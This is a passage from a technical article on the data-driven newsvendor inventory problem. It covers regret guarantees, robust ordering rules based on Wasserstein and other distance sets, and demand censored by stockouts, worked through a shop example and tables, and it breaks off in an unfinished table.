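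Common demand distributions need even fewer records. In Besbes and Mouchtaki's simulations at a critical ratio of 0.9, the empirical order came within 10% of the best cost with 14 records if demand was uniform, and with 20 if it was exponential, lognormal or Pareto. Coming within 5% took 25 records for uniform demand, 40 for exponential or lognormal, and 93 for Pareto. For the shop with normal demand, the average extra cost is about 64, or 11%, with ten records and about 6 with a hundred.

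### When one more record hurts

More records can weaken the guarantee. With four records or fewer, the shop's empirical order is the largest demand so far. Suppose demand is almost always zero and very rarely 1,000. The shop should ignore the rare demand, but each new record raises the chance that it has seen one and will order 1,000. The worst-case relative regret rises from 75% with three records to 100% with four, then falls to 58% with five, when the rule switches to the second-largest demand.

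The cause is rounding, since the empirical order must equal one past demand or the next, and either may be too low or too high for a given number of records. Besbes and Mouchtaki prove that, except in a few cases with very few records, a rule that mixes two neighbouring demands in the sorted record has the lowest worst-case relative regret of any rule based on the records. Using weights that balance the two kinds of mistake, the seller can choose between the two demands at random or order their weighted average, which is at least as good for every distribution.

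With ten records, the shop should order roughly halfway between the eighth and ninth smallest demands. Its worst-case relative regret falls from 30% to 21%. If demand is normal, the average extra cost also falls, from about 64 to just under 50, so the protection costs nothing in this case. The advantage fades as records accumulate, and for both rules the worst case approaches

0.17 / √(η·(1 − η)·n)

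### High critical ratios

According to this formula, the number of records needed for a given relative regret is proportional to 1/(η(1 − η)). This factor is 6.25 at a critical ratio of 0.8 and 101 at 0.99, so the higher ratio requires about 16 times as many records. Reaching 5% relative regret at 0.99 would take about 1,170 records, or more than 22 years of weekly sales. The true number is probably higher, since at a ratio of 0.9 the formula gives 128 records for the same target and the exact calculation gives 210.

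A high order is hard to estimate because it depends on demands that rarely happen. At a ratio of 0.99, a hundred records contain about one demand above the best order. With ten records, there is a 90% chance that every past demand lies below it. In those cases the seller orders too little, because the empirical order never exceeds the largest past demand. Scarf's rule can exceed it, but at this ratio it orders far too much for normally distributed demand.

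Normal demand is again easier than the worst case, and a ratio of 0.99 requires only about seven times as many records as a ratio of 0.8. Very low ratios are also hard in relative terms, because the order then depends on rare low demands and the best possible cost is small. When the loss is measured in money, with mean demand and the sum of the two unit costs held fixed, Chen and Ma's general bound gets worse only as the ratio approaches 1.

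### Demand near the best order

The worst-case guarantee shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many records. For the shop with normal demand, regret shrinks like 1/n, so twice as many records are enough to halve it. Chen and Ma explain the difference and show that every rate in between is possible.

Their proof starts from how far the record of past demands can be from the true demand distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% chance that the share of past demands at or below any level is within 1.36/√n of the true probability, for all levels at once. The empirical order is the point where that share reaches η, so the true probability that it covers demand is also within 1.36/√n of η.

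Regret equals c_u + c_o times the area between the true probability curve and the horizontal line at η, measured from the best order to the actual one. That area fits inside a rectangle. Its height is the error in probability, at most 1.36/√n, and its width is the distance between the two orders. What happens to the width depends on the distribution:

- If demand levels near the best order are reasonably likely, the curve is steep there. The width shrinks in proportion to the height, and the area shrinks like 1/n.
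- If demand never falls in some interval beside the best order, the curve is flat. A tiny error in probability can move the order across the whole gap, and the area shrinks only like 1/√n.

Chen and Ma describe the cases in between with a number β, from 0 for the steep curve to infinity for the flat one. They assume that near the best order q*

|q − q*| ≤ (1/γ)·|P(D ≤ q) − η|^(1/(β+1))

where γ is a constant. Multiplying width by height then gives regret that shrinks like n^(−(β+2)/(2β+2)). With β = 1, for example, where the density of demand can fall to zero right at the best order, the rate is n^(−3/4).

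The proof gives the right rate, but its bound on the extra cost is pessimistic. With a hundred records, the error in probability is at most 0.136 with 95% confidence, so if demand is normal, the shop's order lies between 117 and 161. An order of 161 would cost 105 more than the best order, whereas the average extra cost is about 6.

No rule achieves a faster rate than the empirical order for all distributions with a given β. Chen and Ma prove this with two distributions that are too similar to tell apart reliably from n records but have different best orders. Any rule must do badly with probability at least one third on at least one of them. The empirical order achieves this rate without using β or γ.

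They tested the explanation on uniform, exponential, lognormal and Pareto demand, and on several two-point distributions, with up to 200 records and 10,000 repetitions. For each distribution they calculated how far the order can move when the probability is off by a given amount, and checked whether this predicted which distributions had the highest regret. At a critical ratio of 0.9, it correctly ranked the four continuous distributions for every number of records, with regret rising from uniform to exponential to Pareto to lognormal. At 0.4, it correctly predicted that exponential demand would have lower regret than Pareto with few records and higher regret with many. Some of its predictions for the two-point distributions were wrong, and it does not explain relative regret, which depends on the best possible cost and therefore on the whole distribution.

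The simulations also suggest caution about the 1/n rate. Most smooth distributions reach it in principle, but only once there are enough records to place the order close to the best one. If demand clusters around 80 in ordinary weeks and around 180 in busy ones, with very little in between, the thin stretch acts like a gap when the record is short.

Lyu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for a seller who reorders every period using all past demand. If the demand density is at least *a* within a distance *w* of the best order, cumulative regret over *T* periods grows like log(*T*)/*a*. The distance *w* affects only a fixed amount of regret from the early periods. Their analysis also covers costs that rise more than proportionally with the size of the ordering mistake, for which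 the best order is not a simple quantile of demand.

### Worst cases before and after the data

These guarantees are worst-case, like Scarf's, but they take the worst case at a different point. Scarf's rule takes it after the facts about demand are fixed. Besbes and Mouchtaki fix the ordering rule first, then find the least favourable distribution, and then draw the records from that distribution. Their 30% for the shop is therefore an average over all the records it might collect, calculated before it has seen any.

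If the shop's ten past demands all lie between 50 and 150, they rule out the least favourable distribution, under which demand is zero 65% of the time. The guarantee is still 30% because it doesn't use the recorded values. The seller could instead build an ambiguity set around the observed demands, so that the worst case depends on them. Scarf's guarantee depends on the mean and standard deviation, but it holds only if they are right, and ten records give only estimates of them.

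Neither guarantee is enough to decide which rule to use with a short record. If the shop's demand is normal, Scarf's rule with an estimated mean and standard deviation costs on average about 43 more than the best order with ten records, while the empirical order costs about 64 more. With a hundred records, both cost about 6 more. With a thousand, the empirical order costs about 0.6 more and Scarf's rule about 3 more, because Scarf's order stays slightly wrong for normal demand however long the record is. Scarf's rule does better with ten records because it uses every record to estimate the mean and standard deviation, whereas the empirical order depends mainly on the few demands near one position in the sorted list.

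### Risk-averse sellers

The guarantees change if the seller dislikes risk. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, study a seller who judges a rule by its CVaR, the average profit over the worst share of outcomes. They count both the seller's past demand records and the demand that follows as part of an outcome. Because the order depends on which records the seller has, the rule itself adds to the risk.

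Suppose the shop cares about the worst 80% of outcomes, and demand is zero with probability 0.64 and 100 otherwise. For this distribution, a shop that knew the probabilities would have a CVaR of zero at any order from 0 to 100. The empirical order under CVaR uses a critical ratio of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. However long the record, the share of zeros is above 0.64 about half the time and below it the other half, so the rule keeps switching between ordering nothing and ordering 100. The outcomes are then:

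- a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.32
- no profit or loss with probability 0.5
- a profit of 4,000 with probability 0.18

The worst 80% of these outcomes average −400. Each order is as good as any other on its own, but switching between them costs the seller 400, however many records there are. Switching does no harm to a seller who cares only about average profit, and that seller's worst-case regret shrinks to zero as records accumulate.

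Besbes and Rieger fix this by averaging the demands in a window around the usual position in the sorted record. With n records, the window's size grows like n^(3/4), so it holds about 1,000 of 10,000 records. In the example, the order then stays fairly close to 50 instead of jumping between 0 and 100. The worst-case regret shrinks like n^(−1/4), and they prove that no rule has a faster rate. Halving the worst-case regret therefore takes 16 times as many records.

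If the demand density is positive at the best order, the empirical order converges and its regret under this criterion shrinks like 1/√n. But when a missed sale costs nine times as much as a leftover and the seller considers only the worst 5% of outcomes, the empirical order has a higher worst-case regret than always ordering the maximum possible demand, even with 10,000 records.

Whether this should worry a seller depends on whether the records count as part of the risk. A single shop already has its record, so its order is fixed and only future demand is uncertain. In that case, the empirical order's regret does shrink to zero for bounded demand. Besbes and Rieger instead consider a firm that applies the same rule to many products, locations or seasons, where some records will be misleading. The criterion suits such a firm best when losses tend to occur together or when it judges each product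 separately.

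## Allowing for error in the demand record

A shop with ten past demands does not know the true distribution, but it can expect that distribution to resemble the record. It can take the record, or a curve fitted to it, as a reference distribution. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution within some distance of the reference, and that distance is called the radius. With a radius of zero, the set contains only the reference distribution. The effect of a larger radius depends on how the seller measures distance.

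For the examples below, suppose the shop's ten past demands are 50, 60, 75, 85, 90, 100, 110, 120, 140 and 170, which average 100. The empirical order is 120, though any order from 120 to 140 would have cost the same 550 per period on this record.

### Changing the probabilities

The variation distance adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each level of demand. It runs from 0 to 2, and half of it, written w here, is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Rahimian, Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor Problems with Variation Distance*, use the fact that the worst-case expected cost of any order is then

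w × largest possible cost + (1 − w) × average of the worst 1 − w share of costs

The second average is the CVaR of the cost. The formula holds because the least favourable distribution moves probability w from the cheapest levels of demand to the most expensive one. Suppose the shop orders 120, demand can be anything from 0 to 200, and w is 0.1. The cheapest recorded demand is 120, which costs nothing. Replacing it with a demand of 200, which costs 3,200, raises the expected cost from 550 to 870. If demand had no upper limit, the worst-case cost would be infinite for any w above zero.

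Rahimian and colleagues work with a continuous reference distribution and derive the best order for every radius. Write Q(x) for the x-quantile of the reference distribution. For very large radii only the range of demand matters, and the best order is the one for a seller who knows only a range, which is 160 for the shop if demand runs from 0 to 200. If this range-only order is above the critical-ratio order, the best order is

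q = η·Q(η + w) + (1 − η)·Q(η)

until it reaches the range-only order, where it stays. If the range-only order is the lower one, the order instead falls as η·Q(η) + (1 − η)·Q(η − w). A seller who maximises worst-case profit orders Q(η − w), which falls to the lowest possible demand once w reaches η.

The table applies these formulas to the shop, with a normal curve cut off at 0 and 200 as the reference distribution.

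| Share of probability that can move (w) | Order with lowest worst-case cost | Order with highest worst-case profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 133 |
| 5% | 139 | 127 |
| 10% | 147 | 121 |
| 20% | 160 | 110 |
| 50% | 160 | 79 |
| 80% | 160 | 0 |

Allowing for error raises the order under the cost criterion and lowers it under the profit criterion, because the most expensive demand is 200 for any order below 160, while the least profitable demand is always zero. The cost-based order stays at 160 once w reaches about 16%. If the reference distribution were uniform, the critical-ratio order and the range-only order would be the same, and no radius would change the cost-based order.

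Rahimian and colleagues also identify which levels of demand affect the worst-case cost. As the radius grows, levels near the order quantity stop affecting it, until only the extremes of the range do. They suggest that sellers collect better information about these critical levels, since standard statistical methods often neglect the tails.

Other measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also compare probabilities level by level. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. It is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to a demand that has none in the reference distribution, so a set drawn around the shop's record can only reweight the ten recorded demands. For a small radius, the worst-case cost is roughly the average cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation. Orders of 120 and 140 both cost 550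 on average, but the standard deviation of the cost is 541 at 120 and 336 at 140, so 140 has the lower worst-case cost and the shop should order that amount.

Chen and Xie object that such measures handle unrecorded demand values badly, and true demand probably takes some of those values. The variation distance has a similar problem, because the distance between a list of separate points and a smooth curve is 2, however long the list. A seller who expects smooth demand must therefore fit a curve to the record before building the set of possible distributions.

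### Moving the demands

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far probability has to move. The basic version, type-1, is the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A set of radius r around the record contains every distribution obtained by shifting the recorded demands by at most r units on average.

Suppose c_u is at least c_o and demand has no upper limit. Shifting a demand by one unit changes its cost by at most c_u, so an average shift of r can raise the expected cost by at most r·c_u. The worst case reaches or approaches this limit for every order:

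- If one of the n records is at or above the order, raise it by n·r. The average shift is r, and the expected cost rises by exactly r·c_u.
- If every record is below the order, move a tiny share of probability, ε, up by r/ε. The average shift is again r. Part of the move only uses up leftover stock, but as ε shrinks that part becomes negligible and the increase approaches r·c_u.

So for every order

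worst-case expected cost = average cost on the record + r·c_u

The last term does not contain q, so the empirical order has the lowest worst-case cost for every radius. The radius affects only how much the shop should expect to lose. With a radius of 5, the shop's worst-case cost is 550 + 5 × 40 = 750 at any order from 120 to 140.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, prove a general version. For any convex cost, if demand can be any real number, the worst case equals the average cost on the record plus the radius times the steepest slope of the cost. They note that the newsvendor's steepest slope is the same for every order, so the radius does not affect which order is best. They suggest this could explain why the empirical order does surprisingly well on new data. Their theorem allows negative demand, which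 cannot occur in practice, but the two results agree here because raising demand is enough to produce the worst case.

### When the radius does change the order

The argument holds only if demand has enough room to move in the expensive direction. Suppose the shop's demand cannot exceed 200. At an order of 140, only the records of 140 and 170 can rise at the full cost of 40 per unit. Together they have 90 units of room, an average of 9 across all the records. The best order stays at 140 up to a radius of 9. At a radius of 10 it jumps to 170, where the worst-case cost is 920, compared with 938 at 140. At very large radii it settles at 160, as with the variation distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a linear programme for problems with such limits.

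If c_u is less than c_o, the worst case lowers demand, which cannot fall below zero. Suppose the product costs the shop 35 instead of 10, so that c_u is 15, c_o is 35 and the empirical order is 75. The three records at or below 75 can fall by 185 units in total before they all reach zero, an average of 18.5 over the ten records. The best order stays at 75 up to a radius of 18.5 and drops to about 50 beyond it.

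The type-1 distance also allows a tiny share of probability to move any distance. The type-2 distance restricts such moves by taking the square root of the average squared shift, so long moves count for more. The type-∞ distance does not let any probability move further than the radius. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) uses the type-∞ distance as a contrast to show the limitations of the type-1 set.

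With the type-2 distance, the least favourable distribution shifts the demands above the order up and the others down, by amounts proportional to c_u and c_o. If n·η is a whole number and the shifted demands stay positive, minimising the worst-case cost gives

q = empirical order + (r/2)·(√(c_u/c_o) − √(c_o/c_u))

This is Scarf's rule with the empirical order in place of the mean and the radius in place of the standard deviation. The two rules are similar because a type-2 set around a single demand level μ contains the distributions whose root-mean-square distance from μ is at most r.

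With the type-∞ distance, each record moves up or down by the full radius r, whichever costs more, so the order becomes the empirical order plus (2η − 1)·r. The table compares the three versions for the shop at a radius of 10, with no upper limit on demand. Where several orders tie, it shows the smallest.

| Version | Order | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | 120 | 950 |
| Type-2 | 127.5 | 750 |
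| Type-∞ | 126 | 710 |

In *A data-driven distributionally robust newsvendor model with a Wasserstein ambiguity set*, Lee, Kim and Moon (2021) derive a closed-form order and the worst-case distribution for every version from type-1 upwards, except type-∞. For a seller who judges orders by CVaR, they give a closed-form solution for type-1 and a formulation that a solver can handle for the other versions. In simulations, they compare these orders with those of other robust rules on convergence and performance on new data.

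### Regret and unreliable supply

Chen and Xie combine the type-∞ set with regret. If demand has no known limits, an order minimises the largest regret when the share of records at or below a demand level, averaged over all levels within r of the order, equals η. The empirical order uses the share at a single level, so the regret order is a smoothed version of it and never lies more than r away. For the shop, the regret order is 130 at a radius of 10 and 133 at a radius of 30. A seller who maximises worst-case profit over the same set would order r less than the empirical order.

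They tested the rule in the simulations described earlier, with uniform demand and a price of 12. They set the radius at 200/√n, which is 89 units for five records and 28 for fifty. They did not include the empirical order in their comparison, but its average profit for uniform demand is easy to calculate exactly. The table shows the average profit of both rules as a share of the best possible profit.

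| Unit cost | Rule | 5 records | 15 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Regret, type-∞ set | 96.4% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| | Empirical order | 93.1% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| 6 | Regret, type-∞ set | 91.9% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| | Empirical order | 85.7% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| 9 | Regret, type-∞ set | 71.9% | 86.7% | 95.2% |
| | Empirical order | 38.1% | 82.4% | 94.1% |

The regret order performed best in every comparison, and its advantage was large when there were few demand records and the profit margin was thin. Smoothing probably explains most of this advantage, since with five records the empirical order depends on a single demand. The regret order did less well for exponential demand, earning only 40% of the best profit with five records and a unit cost of 9.

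The same method covers supply that falls short. In this model the supplier delivers a random fraction u of the order, and the seller pays only for what arrives. If the seller knew the joint distribution of u and demand, the best order q would satisfy

E[u × (1 if D ≤ u·q, otherwise 0)] / E[u] = η

This is the critical-ratio rule with each outcome weighted by the fraction delivered. Without that knowledge, the seller lets both the recorded demands and the recorded fractions vary within the radius. The best order has no closed formula, but worst-case regret is convex in the order quantity, and a simple search found the minimum within a tenth of a second.

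In Chen and Xie's simulations, the fraction delivered ranged from 0.4 to 1 and was sometimes correlated with demand. They compared the regret order with the orders for worst-case profit and best-case profit, the average of those two, and the Hurwicz orders described earlier. The regret order earned the most in 33 of 36 settings. At a unit cost of 6, with five records and no correlation, the average order earned 94% of the best profit, the regret order 91%, the Hurwicz order 79% and the worst-case-profit order 58%. The radius was so large that the worst-case-profit rule treated each demand as 89 units lower than recorded, so its poor result is partly due to the radius.

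### How large should the radius be?

One way to set the radius is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, say 95%. If very large demands are rare enough, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that a radius of the form

r = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂·n))^(1/max(m, 2))

does this for a long enough record. Here β is the accepted chance of missing the truth, m is the number of products, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the demand distribution. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) The worst-case cost is then a limit that the true expected cost exceeds with probability at most β.

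The radius shrinks like 1/√n for one product, but only like n^(−1/10) for ten products whose demands the seller models jointly. Halving it for the ten products therefore takes about a thousand times as many records.

Such limits are loose. If the shop's demand is normal, the type-1 distance between its record and the true distribution averages about 16 with ten observations and 5 with a hundred. A radius of 16 would exclude the true distribution in many samples, yet it already adds 640 to the cost on the record. With the record above, the shop's limit would be 1,190, although the empirical order costs about 624 on average. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give several reasons why the limits are loose. The constants make the set larger than necessary, the limit often holds even when the true distribution is outside the set, and the formula ignores the recorded values.

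They recommend testing on held-out data instead. The seller sets aside a fifth of the record, uses the rest to compute a decision for each of many radii, and keeps the radius whose decision does best on the held-out part. In cross-validation, the seller repeats this with a different fifth each time and averages the chosen radii. In their experiments with portfolios of ten assets, performance on new data improved as the radius grew to a critical value, then got worse. Near that value, the share of simulated records in which the promised limit held also rose sharply towards 100%.

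If the radius is too small, actual costs exceed the limit more often than they should, and if it is too large, the limit always holds but the decisions are worse than they need be. For the newsvendor with a type-1 set, every radius leads to the same order, so a badly set one shows only in the limit. With ten records, holding out a fifth leaves only two demands for testing, which is too few to choose between radii with any confidence.

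Rahimian and colleagues choose the radius without held-out data. They compare the robust order with the order for the reference distribution and the order for a known range of demand, then choose a radius that balances the robust order's performance relative to the two. They prove that such a radius always exists in their model. The case for a robust set is stronger when orders also depend on product features, because van der Laan, Teunter and colleagues (2019) found that orders fitted directly to past data missed their service targets.

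### When the true distribution lies outside the set

A confidence guarantee and a held-out test both assume that future demand comes from the distribution that produced the record, so neither gives any protection if demand drifts. Liu and colleagues address this with the penalty described earlier, which allows the least favourable distribution to lie outside the ambiguity set but penalises it by α times its distance from the set. They use the set of distributions with a known mean and standard deviation, and measure distance by the squared type-2 Wasserstein distance.

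The effect of the penalty is easiest to see for a single unit of demand that the seller would have served. Lowering that demand by t units loses p·t in revenue, where p is the price, and adds a penalty of α·t². The net harm is greatest at t = p/(2α), where it equals p²/(4α). This is the same harm as a plain fall in demand of p/(4α) units. The seller should therefore order as if every demand were p/(4α) lower:

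q = Scarf's order − p/(4α)

The formula holds when α is at least p/(2L), where L is the lower of the two demand levels in Scarf's least favourable distribution. For smaller α, the worst case could push the low demand below zero, and the order becomes L·H·α/p, where H is the higher demand level. Scarf's cutoff for ordering nothing is unchanged.

The shop has L = 80, H = 180 and p = 50. If it fully trusts its mean and standard deviation, it should order 130. It should order 117.5 at α = 1, 105 at α = 0.5 and 29 at α = 0.1.

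The penalty also removes the jump in Scarf's rule, under which the shop's order drops from about 250 to zero when the standard deviation passes 200. With α = 1, the order rises to 200 at a standard deviation of 150, then falls smoothly, to 92 at 180 and eventually to zero. A high-margin seller may therefore order less as demand becomes more variable, which never happens under Scarf's rule above the cutoff.

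If the seller uses variation distance instead to measure distance from the set, the order is the smaller of 2α/p and Scarf's order. When α is small, the mean and standard deviation therefore do not affect the order.

### Why a higher price can lead to a smaller order

Under Scarf's rule, and under the critical-ratio formula, a higher price always means a larger order. With the penalty and a fixed α, this is no longer so:

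| Price | Scarf's order | Order with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 130 | 118 |
| 100 | 153 | 128 |
| 180 | 178 | 133 |
| 300 | 204 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 297 | 48 |

A higher price has two opposing effects on the order. It raises the margin, which calls for more stock, but Scarf's order grows only with the square root of the price. It also makes each lost unit of demand more costly, so the same penalty deters drift less, and the allowance p/(4α) grows in proportion to the price. Once the price is high enough, the second effect is larger, and the order falls as the price rises.

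Liu and colleagues present this as a real difference between doubting which distribution in the set is true and doubting the set itself. It depends, however, on keeping α fixed in money per squared unit. A seller who has tripled the price and kept the same α has in effect decided to trust the mean and standard deviation less. Their own formula for choosing α makes it grow almost in proportion to the price:

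α = ½·√(p(p − c) / (ε + δ²))

Here δ is the type-2 distance between the old and new demand distributions, and ε allows for estimation error. With this α, the allowance p/(4α) becomes ½·√(p/(p − c))·√(ε + δ²), which falls slightly as the price rises. The order then increases with the price again.

### Estimation error and drift

The formula for α comes from a guarantee that separates the two sources of error. With a chosen probability, and for a long enough record, the expected profit under the new distribution is at least

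best value of the penalised problem − ½·√(p(p − c)·(ε + δ²))

The allowance ε shrinks like 1/√n as the record grows, but the drift δ can still cause a loss of up to ½·δ·√(p(p − c)). The guarantee assumes that extreme demands are rare.

Suppose the shop has a very long record, and mean demand then falls from 100 to 85 while the shape of the distribution stays the same. The drift δ is 15 and the remaining loss is 335, about a tenth of the profit guaranteed by Scarf's rule. The matching α is 1.49, and the order is 121.6 instead of 130. If demand is normal, the best order after the fall is 119. The shop would have to know the size of the drift in advance.

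### Tests on supermarket data

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a year of daily sales from a supermarket. For the drinking-water product described earlier, they computed orders from one month of data and measured the expected profit in the next. They did this for three pairs of months with low, moderate and high drift.

When drift was low, the empirical order earned more than Scarf's, and the penalised order did not improve on the empirical one for most values of α. With moderate drift, the empirical order earned $3.19, Scarf's rule earned 8% more, and the penalised order earned up to 17% more. With high drift, the empirical order earned $3.24, Scarf's rule earned 36% more, and the penalised order earned up to 82% more. In both of these cases, the order based on a type-2 Wasserstein set around the record, with its radius chosen by cross-validation, earned only about 3% more than the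 empirical order.

The largest gains require the best value of α, which a seller would learn only afterwards. When Liu and colleagues chose α by cross-validation within the first month, the penalised order did little better than Scarf's rule in the two cases with drift. The held-out days came from that same month, so they contained no sign of the coming change. A few observations from the new period, which a test market might supply, brought α closer to its best value. But in the moderate case, one of the two methods for using these observations did only slightly better than cross-validation, and the other did marginally worse.

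They then repeated the test on 100 products, each with a randomly chosen pair of consecutive months. They set α at three fixed fractions of each product's price, which makes the order 25, 5 or 2.5 units lower than Scarf's for products with enough demand. The average profits below combine the separate figures they report for products where the method won and products where it lost.

| α | Products where the penalised order beat both other rules | Average profit, penalised order | Average profit, Scarf's rule | Average profit, empirical order |
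|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price/100 | 28% | 10.7 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Price/20 | 81% | 12.3 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Price/10 | 69% | 11.5 | 10.2 | 10.7 |

Scarf's rule, which guards against every distribution with the old mean and standard deviation, earned about 5% less than the empirical order on average on these products. The penalised order earned 14% more than the empirical order when the penalty was moderate. With the smallest α, which means the least trust in the old mean and standard deviation, it earned much more on some products but less than at least one of the other rules on most.

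The penalty can only lower Scarf's order, so it protects against falling demand but doesn't help a seller who expects demand to grow. Liu and colleagues give an example in which demand rose modestly in the second month and the penalised order earned less than Scarf's for every value of α.

Chen and Xie ran a milder drift test. They drew 50 records from a U-shaped distribution, in which demand was usually close to 0 or 300, and then changed its shape slightly. At a unit cost of 9, the regret order based on the type-∞ set earned between 82% and 89% of the best profit. The minimax-regret order based on the estimated mean and standard deviation lost money on average even without drift, because those two statistics do not capture how often demand is near zero. A rule that used only the estimated mean earned 98% in the same test, but 69% when the unit cost was 3. The type-∞ order came first in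 18 of the 36 drift settings, some of which had normal demand.

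## When stockouts hide part of demand

The empirical order and the sets drawn around a sales record both need complete records of demand. But when the shelf is empty, later customers leave no trace, and the seller knows only that demand was at least as large as the stock. Researchers call such demand censored. Here are five weeks at the shop:

| Week | Stock | True demand | Sales | What the shop can infer |
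|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 85 | Demand was 85 |
| 2 | 100 | 140 | 100 | Demand was at least 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 60 | Demand was 60 |
| 4 | 150 | 110 | 110 | Demand was 110 |
| 5 | 150 | 120 | 120 | Demand was 120 |

With a critical ratio of 0.8, the empirical order is the fourth smallest of the five demands, which is 120. If the shop uses its sales figures instead, the order is 110, because sales in the busiest week look like those of an average week.

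The usual correction comes from Kaplan and Meier (1958), who devised it for incomplete records in statistics. Each week starts with a weight of one fifth. The shop goes through the sales from smallest to largest, and when it reaches a stockout, it shares that week's weight equally among the weeks with higher sales. Weeks 4 and 5 each gain 0.1 from week 2, which raises their weights to 0.3. The estimated chance that demand is at most 110 becomes 0.7, so the order is 120 again. This works only because the shop stocked 150 in some weeks. If it had always stocked 100, no week would have had higher sales than week 2, so the shop could not have reassigned that week's weight.

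### How low orders hide more demand

A shop that treats its sales as demand can keep lowering its orders. Suppose demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 40, and the shop starts at the best order, 133.7. After many periods at that stock, its sales average 95.5 with a standard deviation of 33. The normal formula then gives an order of about 124. The lower stock hides more of the high demands, and the next orders are 119 and 117. The order settles near 113, where the shop runs out in 37% of periods instead of 20% and its expected cost is 645, about 15% more than at the best order.

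The empirical order has a similar fault when the shop calculates it from sales, because it can never exceed the largest past stock. After ten periods with a stock of 133.7, there is a 68% chance that the new order is lower and no chance that it is higher.

### When past records are enough

Even unlimited sales records may not reveal the best order quantity. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, work out when they do. Let B be the largest past stock level and ρ the probability that demand is below B. With enough records, the seller can learn the demand distribution below B but not its shape above B. Their ambiguity set therefore contains every distribution that matches the true one below B.

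If ρ is at least η, all these distributions have the same best order, which is below B, so the seller can learn it even though some demand remains hidden. If ρ is less than η, the best order depends on the hidden part of demand, and the seller cannot learn it from any number of records at the same stock levels. For the shop with normal demand, the seller can learn the best order if the largest past stock is 150, which gives a ρ of 0.89, but not if it is 120, which gives a ρ of 0.69.

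Earlier studies of sales records assumed that the seller had often stocked more than the best order. A seller who does not know the best order cannot check this. The condition on ρ is easier to test, because the shop can calculate what share of the periods when it stocked B ended with leftovers. If that share is clearly above 80%, the record is good enough.

### Hedging against hidden demand

When the record is not good enough, the minimax-regret order guards against two extremes. Hidden demand could all lie exactly at B, in which case every unit above B goes to waste and an order q has a regret of

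c_o·(q − B)

Or it could all lie at M, the highest level that the best order might take. The units between q and M would then each sell with probability 1 − ρ, and the regret of leaving them out is

(c_u + c_o)·(η − ρ)·(M − q)

Hssaine and Sinclair prove that no other distribution in the set is worse for an order between B and M. The two regrets are equal at

q = B + (M − B)·(η − ρ)/(1 − ρ)

and the regret there, which no rule can avoid in the worst case, is c_o·(q − B). The table applies the formula to the shop with normal demand.

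| Largest past stock | Order if M = 200 | Unavoidable regret | Order if M = 300 | Unavoidable regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 1,600 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 165 | 853 | 236 | 1,564 |
| 100 | 160 | 600 | 220 | 1,200 |
| 120 | 148 | 281 | 183 | 633 |
| 130 | 138 | 82 | 150 | 200 |
| 134 or more | 134 | 0 | 134 | 0 |

If the shop has never held any stock, it has learned nothing about demand from past sales, and the formula reduces to the rule for a known range. Raising the largest past stock from 100 to 130 removes most of the regret.

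The seller has to choose M, the upper bound on demand, because it cannot be estimated from sales. A run of stockouts at 120 is consistent with 121 customers or a million, so without M the worst-case regret would be infinite. When the largest past stock is 120, the order is 148 if M is 200 and 183 if M is 300. If demand is normal, ordering 148 costs about 593, only slightly less than the 596 for staying at 120. The benefit of the larger order is in the worst case, where it reduces regret from 434 to 281.

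These formulas assume that the seller knows ρ. With N periods at the largest past stock, Hssaine and Sinclair's rule estimates it as the share that ended with leftovers, and allows a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), where δ sets the accepted risk of error:

- If the share exceeds η by at least the margin, order the empirical order from those periods.
- If it falls short of η by more than the margin, use the hedging formula.
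- Otherwise, order B.

The rule ignores sales at lower stock levels because they would bias the estimates. Its worst-case regret exceeds the unavoidable part by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N, and apart from logarithmic factors no rule has a faster rate. With 100 periods and δ = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, the margin is about 0.1, so the shop would repeat its largest past stock level whenever between 70% and 90% of those periods ended with leftovers.

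They tested the rule on uniform demand from 0 to 100, with a critical ratio of 0.9 and 500 records at each of two stock levels. The best order was 89. When the largest past stock was 57, worst-case regret was 3% above the unavoidable level for the rule and 320% above it for the Kaplan–Meier order. When the largest past stock was 95, both methods had costs within 0.2% of the lowest possible.

They also used three months of sales of 863 perishable products in 898 Chinese grocery stores, where items ran out on 31% of days on average. The records were good enough for 83% of the items if a missed sale costs 3 times as much as a leftover, but for only 49% if it costs 49 times as much. Where the records were good enough, the Kaplan–Meier order did better, with an average worst-case regret of at most 1.3, against 2.9 to 6.4 for a version of the new rule that uses all stock levels. On the other items,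 at the highest cost ratio, the Kaplan–Meier order's regret was at least 26 above the unavoidable level, compared with 1.9 above for the new rule. This last comparison favours the new rule by design. The data don't show demand above the largest stock, so the score is a worst case, and the researchers chose M, setting it at 2.5 times the largest past stock.

### What a few full records are worth

Kumar and Mouchtaki extend Besbes and Mouchtaki's worst-case analysis to censored records, using absolute instead of relative regret. They show that the search for the least favourable distribution is manageable, and that its size depends on the number of different past stock levels, not the number of records.

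Their main example has 50 past periods and a critical ratio of 0.8. In the shop's units, the shop stocked 160 in most periods and 200 in a few. Demand never exceeds 200, so the shop saw all of it in those few periods. The table converts their worst-case regrets into money.

| Periods with a stock of 200 | Kaplan–Meier order | Their new rule |
|---|---|---|
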